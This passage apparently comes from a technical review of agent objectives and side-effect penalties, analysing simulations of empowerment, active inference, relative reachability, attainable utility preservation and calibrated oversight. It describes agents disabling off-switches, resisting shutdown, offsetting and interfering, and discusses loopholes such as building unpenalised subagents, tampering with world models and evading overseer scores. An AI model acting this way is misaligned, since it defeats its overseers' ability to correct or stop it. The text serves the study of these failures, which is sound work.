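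The active inference agent kept to one food source, although it had no preference for food as such, partly because food keeps it away from zero energy. By the paper's formula, standing on a source also reduces ambiguity by 0.69 nats at every step, because one of the two readings is no longer random. The agent cannot be sure whether the source will be full at the next step, so its predicted energy has an entropy of 0.50 nats, and this uncertainty reduces risk.

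With a discount factor of 0.99, these two savings add up to 119 nats over the agent's future, more than the terminal cost of 100 that the main experiments assign to being dead. The agent therefore had a strong reason to stay at a source even when it was not hungry, and part of this reason came from random variation it could not control.

Staying put is also a good way to survive in this world. An agent that has just found its source empty has an 83% chance of getting food if it waits there for eight steps, compared with about a 50% chance of finding food at the other source after an eight-step walk. An agent whose only goal is survival therefore has little use for the second source, and losing access to it would hardly matter.

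Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also tested a version in which visiting a source could change how fast it ran out, and found similar behaviour. But with the parameter values they list, a full source has the same 80% chance of staying full whether or not the agent is there. Unless the simulations used other values, the second version is not an independent check.

### Longer lives in a smaller space

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then varied d, the inverse temperature of the active inference agent, which makes its choices less random as it rises.

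The agent chose fairly randomly at d = 0.5 and lived for an average of 539 steps, compared with 4,883 steps at d = 10. Over the same range, the entropy of its position fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 15 cells to an even spread over two.

With d up to 1, the agent visited both sources in 80–85% of episodes and covered 22 or 23 of the 25 cells in a typical life. It visited both sources in only half of the episodes at d = 1.6, and in only 5% at d = 2.5. At d = 10, it spent 99.8% of its time on a single source.

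The agent still died because its food source sometimes stayed empty for too long. An agent with full energy starves after 30 steps without food. At the stated refill rate, about one empty spell in 650 lasts that long, and a new empty spell begins every ten steps on average. An agent that began every spell with full energy and never left its source would survive for about 6,500 steps. The observed 4,883 steps is of the same order, so the agent was close to the limit for a one-source strategy.

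At d = 0.8, the active inference agent lived about as long as the MOP agent and chose its actions with similar randomness. However, it travelled between the sources less often (3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the MOP agent) and spent more of its time on a source (41%, compared with 26%).

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that MOP achieves both exploration and survival, while active inference trades one for the other. This fairly describes the results at d = 0.8, but MOP was designed to produce something close to this kind of exploration. Someone who wanted the agent to live as long as possible would choose the active inference agent with a high d, even though it stays in one corner.

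The effect of random choice also depends on whether an error is reversible. An agent that randomly steps away from the food loses a little energy, which it can usually regain, but a random step can kill it when it has only one unit of energy left. Both the MOP agent and the active inference agent became less random as their energy fell, but the designer's choice of d set the active inference agent's overall level of randomness.

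### Changing the price of death

The prior and the discount factor determine the terminal cost, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also set it to other values by hand. They compared three values and left the rest of the world unchanged.

| Terminal cost in nats | Preference it implies for death, if each living state has a weight of 1 | Behaviour at low to moderate inverse temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Rates being nearly dead above having full energy |
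| 100 | 0.37 | Survives and explores, and becomes less random when hungry |
| 1,382 | 0.000001 | Lives much longer, in a smaller area, and hardly varies its actions when energy is low |

At a cost of 0, the agent was random and self-destructive for values of d up to about 2.5, probably for the same reason as in episodes that end at G. The agent incurs the 13.8-nat penalty for death only once, while every step away from both sources adds 1.39 nats of ambiguity. An agent that expects to wander for a long time can therefore lower its total by dying early. An agent with a higher d stays at a source, where ambiguity is lower, so it has less to gain from dying.

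The agent was extremely careful at 1,382, the value that follows from the prior. When it had less than about 10 to 15 units of energy, it chose almost deterministically at every value of d.

A MOP agent can lose at most 161 nats by dying in this grid. The terminal cost of 100 used in the main comparison is closer to that maximum than 1,382 is, which may explain some of the similarity between the two agents at low d. MOP has no separate terminal cost to tune, but changing its discount factor or number of actions would change how much it loses by dying.

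At high d, the three costs gave nearly the same behaviour. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that the terminal cost then adds almost the same amount to every action's score, so it has little effect on an agent that always takes the action with the lowest score. This applies while every available action carries a similar chance of eventual death. It would not apply at the door to cell G, where only one action leads straight into the terminal state.

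The test is the clearest evidence in these simulations that the two objectives can lead to different behavior. Changing a single number made the active inference agent avoid death instead of seeking it. The empowerment agent's calculation contains no such number, so it would have behaved the same way at all three settings.

### A terminal state worth entering

In the grid worlds and the cart-pole, the terminal state is a failure. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, instead study a maze where the agent has to enter an absorbing state to reach its preferred outcome. They propose empowerment as a measure of agency and calculate it from an active inference agent's own beliefs.

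The maze is a small version of the T-maze, with cheese in one arm, a shock in the other and a cue that is always correct. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue. It makes two moves but plans only one step ahead. The researchers set its beliefs about the maze by hand to match the true probabilities.

Before the first move, the agent has one bit of empowerment. Going left and going right each give even odds of cheese or shock, so they count as a single option, and visiting the cue is the other. If the agent enters an arm, its empowerment falls to zero. If it visits the cue, all three actions then have different, predictable results, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

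The active inference agent visits the cue first because the cue provides one bit of information. Wilson and colleagues conclude that an agent minimizing free energy raises its empowerment by exploring, and doesn't need empowerment as a separate objective. They add that an agent with mistaken beliefs, or one that prefers to see the same observation twice, may enter an arm first and lose its empowerment.

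Their conclusion holds for the first move. On the second, the agent goes to the cheese, and its empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to zero. An agent that maximized empowerment would also visit the cue first, but it would then choose the cue again and never eat. The two objectives favor the same action while the agent is gathering information, but different actions once it has enough information to act on.

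Wilson and colleagues use the three empowerment values to distinguish low, intermediate and high agency. But a single agent can have all three values within two moves, so the values describe its situation and knowledge more than the kind of agent it is. The measure also leaves out preferences, so an agent that preferred the shock would have the same empowerment at each point as one that preferred the cheese.

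Wilson and colleagues call this potential empowerment. Actual empowerment, by contrast, counts only the choices the agent would make given its preferences. Their example is a footballer in front of an open goal, who could send the ball anywhere but will only shoot. An agent that loves cheese always visits the cue and then takes the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout. Actual empowerment would therefore not help preserve options that the agent does not already intend to use.

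The result also depends on what counts as an observation. In a common software version of the T-maze, the agent sees its position separately from the reward. Going left and going right then produce different observations even before the agent knows where the cheese is, so its empowerment is already at its maximum and the cue can't raise it. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. This would give the expected increase at the cue, but empowerment would then exclude options that affect only things the agent has no preferences about.

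### How far the comparisons reach

When the prior disfavours death, the simulated agents behave similarly, and both stay near food or keep the pole upright. The T-maze calculation and the terminal-cost test indicate that this similarity depends on the prior, but neither compares the two agents when the prior favours a terminal state. Wilson and colleagues measure empowerment without running an agent that maximizes it, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote vary the terminal cost only for the active inference agent. The sharpest disagreement between the objectives, over whether to enter a cell like G when the preference is high, is therefore derived mathematically and not tested in these simulations.

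A designer could easily add a direct test to the two-source grid by putting a one-way door in one corner, raising the preference for the cell behind it step by step, and recording when each agent goes through. According to the formulas, the active inference agent will enter once the preference is high enough, while the empowerment agent will never enter, provided the cell is within its horizon and offers no control.

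The empowerment agent was also at a disadvantage because it looked only five steps ahead in both grid worlds, while the active inference agent looked 200 steps ahead in one and had an effective horizon of 100 in the other. Extending the empowerment agent's horizon to ten steps in the two-source world would raise the number of action sequences for each state from 3,125 to about 9.8 million. The agent may therefore have stayed near one source more because longer horizons require so much computation than because the objective favours staying there.

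Moreno-Bote, who helped develop MOP, co-wrote the 2023 workshop paper and both later comparisons. All three evaluate the agents largely by how varied their behaviour is, which favours MOP, the objective that maximizes variety. The authors also report results less favourable to MOP, such as that the active inference agent lives much longer at high d, and readers can check their formulas independently. But a group more interested in safety might have first reported how often and why each agent died, and then how much of the grid it visited.

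The worlds are small, and the agents know the rules of those worlds. In a more complex simulation, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a MOP agent to control a four-legged robot without a task reward, and it learned to walk, spin and sometimes jump without falling. But they compared it only with a reward maximizer, so the experiment provides no evidence about how empowerment or active inference agents would behave with a body that complex.

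Dying is the only irreversible event in the grid worlds and the cart-pole. An empty food source refills, a swinging pole can return to any earlier position, and an agent that leaves a room can come back. The simulations therefore don't include cases where an agent breaks an object that someone else needs but is unharmed itself.

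## Side-effect penalties based on reachability and attainable utility

A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would also have to think of the carpet, the cat and anything else the robot might damage. Researchers relate this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged.

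A side-effect penalty stands in for the items the designer didn't list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for a step as

r(s, a) − β d(s′; b)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the state the agent ends up in, and b is the baseline state that the penalty compares with s′. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference, and β sets how much it counts. Designers can choose b and d separately, and the two choices cause different faults.

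The extra term is a penalty rather than a ban because some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the agent still breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it won't walk through the vase just to save a second or two.

### Getting back to the start

The simplest measure is how hard it would be to return to the starting state. The reachability of state y from state x is

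R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and the maximum runs over all ways of acting. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Without discounting (γ = 1), it is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(s′; b), with the starting state as b.

This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without further penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would carry the same penalty. When the task requires an irreversible action, the agent has no incentive to avoid unnecessary ones.

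### The pushed box

In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the fault using a Sokoban-like puzzle in which a box blocks the agent's way. The room below works the same way. The agent (@) has to reach the exit (*) and can push the box (X) but not pull it.

```
# # # # # #
# . @ # # #
# . X . . #
# # . . . #
# # # . * #
# # # # # #
```

The shortest route takes five moves and begins by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. A seven-move route goes around to the left of the box and pushes it right, so the agent could later push it back from the other side.

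Strictly speaking, both pushes are irreversible. If the agent pushes the box right and then back, it ends up on the far side of the box and can't return to the square where it began. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 for both, so the agent takes the shorter route.

Relative reachability replaces the single target state with an average over all states:

d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(s′; s), 0)

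The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. Each state contributes the amount by which it is harder to reach now than from the baseline. States that are easier to reach now contribute nothing.

If a state consists of the agent's position and the box's position, and the exit is treated as an ordinary square, the agent can reach 60 states from the start. After pushing the box into the corner, it can reach only the 10 states in which the box is in that corner. After pushing the box to the right instead, it can still reach 47. Without discounting, the penalty is 50/60 (0.83) for the push into the corner and 13/60 (0.22) for the push to the right. If the agent loses 1 point per move and each push is penalized once, it takes the safer route when β exceeds about 3.2.

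In the published experiment, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the safe route and agents with the unreachability penalty did not, whichever baseline the researchers used. But for each penalty, the researchers chose the β that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. The results therefore indicate how well each penalty can work at its best setting, which a designer who doesn't know the side effects in advance might not find.

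Relative reachability becomes less sensitive as damage accumulates. In a room where the agent can only break vases, each breakage halves the number of states it can still reach, so the undiscounted penalty for k broken vases is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5, the first ten together add about 0.999, and another ninety add less than 0.001.

The average also depends on how finely the model divides the world. In the example world with hall H, entering cell G makes three of the four locations unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75. If G is the 16-cell annex, the agent loses the same three rooms, but the penalty is only 0.16 because they are now 3 of 19 locations. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. That would correct the imbalance, but people would have to provide some of the information that the penalty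 was supposed to replace.

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, learn a penalty that doesn't level off as damage accumulates. They record an agent acting at random and fit a function h of the state that tends to rise over time. Since random actions often break vases and rarely mend them, states with more broken vases get higher values of h. They then subtract β max(h(s′) − h(s), 0) from the agent's reward at each step. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one.

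The method requires no baseline and no model of what would have happened otherwise. Rahaman and colleagues chose recordings of random behaviour to learn h, because recordings of a skilled repairer could produce a function that places broken vases before whole ones. But random behaviour may never uncover the irreversible actions that matter in a complicated world. The penalty also applies to every rise in h, so an agent loses reward for irreversible events it did not cause.

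### What the agent would have changed anyway

A baseline is meant to separate the agent's effects from other changes. The starting state is a poor baseline in an environment that changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach states in which the dish is intact, so an agent with the starting state as its baseline avoids a penalty by taking the dish away. Agents with relative reachability and this baseline showed this behavior, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference, while agents with no penalty mostly left the dish alone.

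An inaction baseline avoids this. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has nothing to gain from stopping the meal.

The same baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work when its task is to prevent something. In another of the simulated worlds, a belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Without the agent, the vase would break, so as long as it is intact, the present differs from the baseline and the agent may keep receiving a penalty. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Offsetting occurred with discounted relative reachability but not with the undiscounted version, which doesn't penalize taking the vase off because that action is reversible.

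A stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's last action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, it would also break if the agent did nothing for that step, so the agent receives no penalty.

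Designers can deal with the delay by simulating both branches further, with the agent doing nothing in either. In these inaction rollouts, the vase breaks in one branch and stays intact in the other. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all future steps, discounting later ones, so that the penalty isn't limited to effects within a fixed window.

With the stepwise baseline and these rollouts, relative reachability passed all three tests (the sushi, the vase and the box). The result still depends on how inaction is defined. A driverless car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would not be penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. A baseline of following the road would be better, but the designer would then have to specify sensible default behaviour for every task.

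### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability weights every state equally. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead measure how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. They consider a designer who has written the wrong reward and will want to correct it. The correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed equipment that the correct task needs. But spilled paint or broken machinery hinders many goals, so an agent that remains able to pursue several arbitrary goals will often remain able to pursue the right one.

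Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the largest discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and pursuing that reward from then on. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The AUP penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty from changing when all auxiliary rewards are multiplied by the same constant. Like empowerment, attainable utility concerns what an agent could do, but it measures how well the agent could achieve particular goals.

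The penalty can depend heavily on the choice of auxiliary goals. Suppose an agent in hall H has a discount factor of 0.9 and one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in room A. Entering G reduces the goal's attainable value from 8.1 to zero, so the scaled penalty is 1. If the goal instead rewards time spent in G, entering now rather than waiting a step raises the value only from 8.1 to 9, so the penalty is 0.11, even though entering G is just as irreversible. Choosing goals at random offers some protection, because if each goal assigns independent random rewards to the four locations, G will be the best location for only about a quarter of the goals.

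Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random for most of their tests, and found that five were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect in a box-pushing level. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is generally correlated with the ability to achieve others. The tests used small grids with one built-in side effect each, where a wrong push rules out much of what the agent could otherwise do. A random set of rewards would be more likely to miss a harm that affects only a few unusual goals.

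### Five grid worlds

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability, with an ordinary learner without a penalty, and with versions of AUP that each change one design choice. They used five worlds, each with a different way to go wrong:

- In Options, the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner on the way to its goal.
- In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent can bump into them.
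- In Correction, the agent will soon be shut down unless it disables an off-switch.
- In Offset, the agent earns its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and can then put it back.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent can block it.

The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 points from a score that the agent never saw.

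| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
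| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

AUP passes all five worlds, relative reachability passes three, and the agent without a penalty passes two, Offset and Interference. The unpenalized agent passes these two because the penalty causes the bad behaviour in those worlds. Without it, the agent takes its reward and has no reason to put the vase back or stop the pallet.

The table's version of relative reachability uses the inaction baseline and penalizes only decreases. In the last two rows, AUP fails the same tests when it is given these features one at a time. Turner and colleagues therefore expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized increases as well as decreases. This makes the gap between three passes and five better evidence for those two design choices than for replacing states with auxiliary goals. They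 claim that using auxiliary goals takes less computation, since relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, while AUP requires one value function per auxiliary goal.

The successful AUP agent also had a perfect model of each world and planned nine steps ahead. The model-free version failed Correction.

### Why a penalty on decreases misses the off-switch

Although a designer would normally welcome an agent becoming better at something, penalizing such improvement discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch. If the agent in Correction does nothing, it shuts down and can no longer pursue any goal, so its attainable values are zero. If it disables the switch, it stays on and those values are positive.

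A measure that counts only decreases subtracts the new value from the baseline value and replaces negative results with zero. Disabling the switch makes the new value higher than the baseline, so the penalty is zero and the agent goes on to collect its task reward. AUP uses the absolute difference, which is about as large as possible here because staying on changes the agent's ability to pursue nearly every goal.

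Even absolute differences fail to deter the agent from disabling its off-switch if it compares only one step. After waiting one step, the agent could still disable the switch at the next, so its attainable value is almost as high as if it had disabled the switch at once. In the example in *Conservative Agency*, the only auxiliary reward is for remaining on. The one-step penalty is 1, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the tests. Inaction rollouts give the larger penalty because they simulate the agent doing nothing until it shuts down.

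Krakovna and colleagues report the same split for the inaction baseline. Variants that counted only decreases disabled the switch, while variants that counted all changes left it alone. With a starting-state baseline, all of their variants left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible, but the AUP agent in the table that used this baseline disabled it. The two groups implemented their agents differently, so the behaviour with this baseline may depend on implementation details. Krakovna and colleagues also note that their result for the inaction baseline does not hold in a world where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

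Penalizing increases has a cost too. It can discourage useful changes, because building a tool or opening a road also makes more goals attainable.

AUP can also discourage the agent from finishing its task, whether it counts all changes or only decreases. In most of these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and every auxiliary value drops to zero, so the penalty equals SCALE. The reward for finishing is then 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Similarly, the empowerment-driven taxi would not deliver its passenger if delivery were modelled as an absorbing state.

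### Future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a penalty from the reason people care about side effects, which is that they may want something else from the same environment later. In their setup, an agent finishes its current task and then receives an unknown second one, starting from the state it left behind. If the agent broke a vase during the first task, it can't earn a reward for putting flowers in that vase during the second.

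Each possible future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. The agent receives an auxiliary reward

β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ]

where F(i) is the probability of task i and N is the number of steps it would take from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, because the discount factor here doubles as the probability that the current task continues. Returning to the starting state is one of the possible tasks, so this reward covers everything that the simple reversibility penalty covers. Finishing is no obstacle here, since the future task continues from the final state.

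In this form, the agent has a reason to interfere. A person's dinner is useful for any future task that involves it, so the agent does better if it takes the food away before the person eats it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent earns the reward for a task only when both agents have reached the target. In a deterministic world, if the target is n steps away for one agent and n′ for the other, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two.

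If a target is three steps away for the reference agent but five for the real agent, the real agent receives γ⁵ instead of γ³. If the real agent needs only two steps, it still receives γ³, so it gains nothing from making the task easier than it is for the reference agent. If the reference agent can't reach the target at all, the task adds no reward. In all three cases, the shortfall is max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0), where n′ and n are the numbers of steps the reference agent and the real agent need. This is relative reachability's penalty for that state. The paper proves that, in a deterministic world without a task reward, no other behaviour earns more of this auxiliary reward than the baseline policy, so the agent has no incentive to interfere.

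The derivation gives relative reachability a rationale that it lacked, and it also treats the off-switch the same way decrease-only penalties do. If doing nothing leads to a shutdown after which no task is achievable, every task drops out of the auxiliary reward, which then gives the agent no reason to leave the switch alone.

Krakovna and colleagues also return to the inaction baseline and justify it with an example. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. A stepwise penalty with rollouts penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the door stays open in the rollout. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline instead runs from the start of the episode, the vase is intact in the baseline, so the agent has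 a reason to close the door.

Closing the door is a kind of offsetting, since the agent undoes its own earlier effect. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, conclude that some offsetting is desirable, at least over short periods. Undoing a change made long ago is more dangerous, because other people may rely on it by then. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent compare a whole plan of limited length with doing nothing over the same period. This would restrict offsetting to that period, but harm that appears later would not be counted.

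Both this method and AUP measure what the agent itself can still do. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-task reward as depending on the agent's own ability to complete tasks, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects to both methods on the same grounds.

### Larger worlds

The grids in these experiments are tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating or destroying cells, and can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it. According to the paper, relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large and changeable.

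Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, did this for AUP. SafeLife has billions of states, so learning random goals defined over individual states was impractical. Instead, they let an agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. They then trained a second network to estimate how much of this reward the agent could attain, and finally trained the agent on its task with the AUP penalty.

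The comparison agent was trained with the same learning algorithm (PPO) but without a penalty. Side effects are the difference between the green patterns at the end of an episode and the patterns that would have been there if the agent had not acted.

| Task | Side effects relative to the agent without a penalty | Task reward relative to the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
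| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP clearly reduces side effects, but the size of the reduction varies widely. A cruder penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, though its agents earned less reward. In the fourth task, where the world changes by itself, agents with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward.

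The auxiliary reward also mattered more than the earlier results suggested. Replacing the trained compression with a random one removed most of the benefit in three of the four tasks. The results with four and eight auxiliary rewards surprised the researchers, because adding rewards had reduced side effects in the small grids. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. Most of the tests used the same randomly generated levels for training and evaluation, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

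### Ways around the penalty

In their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel divide the problem into choosing a baseline, measuring impact and predicting an action's effects, and they consider prediction neglected. Every penalty in this family relies on the agent's model of the world, so an agent that revises its model may also change what counts as a large effect. An agent that could tamper with its model would have an incentive to do so, since it could then predict small effects while causing large ones.

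A second loophole arises when a penalty measures the agent's own abilities. An agent penalized for becoming more capable can build a helper that the penalty doesn't cover, or persuade a person to act for it. According to Naiff and Goel, this gets around penalties on increases in ability but not penalties on decreases. AUP passes Correction because it penalizes increases, so a subagent can bypass that part of the penalty. Reachability penalties can also fail, since an agent that has gained enough power can cause great changes and still reach nearly everything it could before.

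They also doubt that designers can tune the penalty weight safely. The natural procedure is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. This works only if behaviour changes gradually and people notice when the agent leaves the safe range. Some effects may take years to appear, and the agent may foresee them even if its designers do not.

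### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight adjust itself. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, keeps AUP's comparison with a baseline action a₀ but replaces the auxiliary value functions with arbitrary scores from a panel of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller AI model, a hand-written rule or anything else that assigns a number to an action. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

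U(s, a) − λₜ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own rating of the action and qᵢ is the score from overseer i. After each action the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is the step size. Harmful actions raise the weight, and harmless ones gradually lower it.

The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. Assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the baseline action never causes a loss, and that every other candidate action differs from it in the overseers' total score. There is then some weight λ̄ at which the penalty outweighs any advantage and the agent always chooses the baseline action. Once the weight reaches λ̄, losses stop and it starts to fall, so it can never rise above λ̄ + η. Starting from λ₀ at or below that limit, the average loss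 over the first t + 1 actions is therefore at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / (t + 1)

This is true for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses. The second term shrinks as the agent takes more actions, but it can be large at first. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, it is 0.11 after 100 actions, so a target of 5% guarantees only that the average is at most 16%.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games whose players can win by lying, stealing or hurting people. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for concerns such as harm and honesty. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

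| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates were close to their targets, much closer than the theorem guarantees after 100 steps. In the first game, the agent with a 15% target lost no reward, but in the second it lost about a fifth of its reward even with the loosest target. The method also kept close to its targets in a software-engineering test, where weaker models reviewed code from a stronger model that sometimes had instructions to include security flaws. However, the agent solved fewer problems than it did without oversight.

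The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations, based on the same violation counts that determined the loss. This made one part of the problem easy, because the agent always had a fallback that was safe by definition. In the software test, four different ways of choosing the baseline all gave rates within about one percentage point of the target, which is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on a perfect choice.

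To compare their calibrated agent with AUP, Overman and Bayati built a 10-by-12 grid in which eight species become plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent harms whatever lives in a cell when it enters. In the 70-step runs they show, AUP with a fixed weight caused 88 units of harm in summer and 19 in winter, while the calibrated agent caused 61 and 55. In winter, AUP waited in one place for up to 33 steps and visited only 19 cells, while the calibrated agent visited 36. Calibration made the agent more active when the risk was low, as intended. But the calibrated agent's total harm over the two runs was 116, slightly more than AUP's 107, because calibration controls how often harm occurs and not how much. The comparison shown uses only one fixed weight, and a different weight might have done better.

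Controlling an average loss rate is a weak safeguard against irreversible harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. If an agent destroys something irreplaceable in its first action and causes no further loss, its average loss after 100 actions is 1%, which meets every target in the table. The weight rises only after the damage has occurred.

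Replacing value functions with arbitrary scores also weakens the link between the penalty and the agent's options. AUP penalizes entering cell G because the agent could no longer pursue certain goals there, whereas the penalty in the calibrated version depends on whatever the overseers score. If they check only whether an action is honest and harmless to people, an agent could lock itself in G without any penalty, because entering G deceives and injures no one.

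## What each objective does with broken objects, off-switches and other people's options

Researchers designed relative reachability and AUP to limit side effects. Empowerment and expected free energy had other purposes, and agents that follow them can break vases, trap crates, disable off-switches and lock people in.

No known simulation puts an active inference agent in any of these four cases. The closest test of an empowerment agent is the Sokoban study by Anthony and colleagues, in which the player often freed boxes that a wrong push would have trapped. The table's verdicts on these two agents otherwise follow from the agents' definitions, assuming that the agent knows the rules and looks far enough ahead to foresee the loss. The table uses the version of relative reachability that counts only decreases and has the inaction baseline, and the version of AUP that has the stepwise baseline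 with inaction rollouts.

| Case | Empowerment | Expected free energy | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a vase | Usually avoids it if the agent senses the vase, otherwise ignores it | Depends on the prior; ignores a vase that the prior leaves out | Penalizes it | Penalizes it |
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Avoids it if the agent senses the crate | Depends on the prior | Penalizes it | Penalizes it |
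| The agent's own shutdown | Resists it | Resists, accepts or seeks it, depending on the prior | Doesn't deter the agent from disabling the switch | Deters the agent from disabling the switch |
| Locking a person in | Ignores the person's loss and may gain from it | Depends on the prior | Penalizes it, unless the agent can unlock the door | Penalizes it if the auxiliary goals involve the person, unless the agent can unlock the door |

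### The vase and the crate

An empowerment agent ignores a vase that it can't sense, much as the flying agents in the block world ignored the loss of the blocks they destroyed. If the agent can sense the vase, keeping it intact can add up to one bit of empowerment, because the agent can still choose whether to break it. So the agent tends to leave the vase whole, but only to keep the option of breaking it. If the vase blocks a doorway that would let the agent reach four times as many places, clearing the doorway adds two bits, so the agent breaks the vase.

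The same reasoning can lead an agent to interfere. Empowerment has no baseline, so an agent that senses a dish of sushi loses options when a customer eats it, just as it would if it had spoiled the dish itself.

An active inference agent takes the vase's condition into account only if its prior covers that condition. Suppose the agent can reach its target in one step by knocking the vase over, or in three steps by walking around it. The prior favours the target 100 to 1 over any other place. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour adds 8.7 nats to the total the agent minimises. Breaking the vase adds ten times the logarithm of the odds that the prior gives to an intact vase, because the vase stays broken. The agent therefore walks around the vase only if those odds exceed 2.4 to 1.

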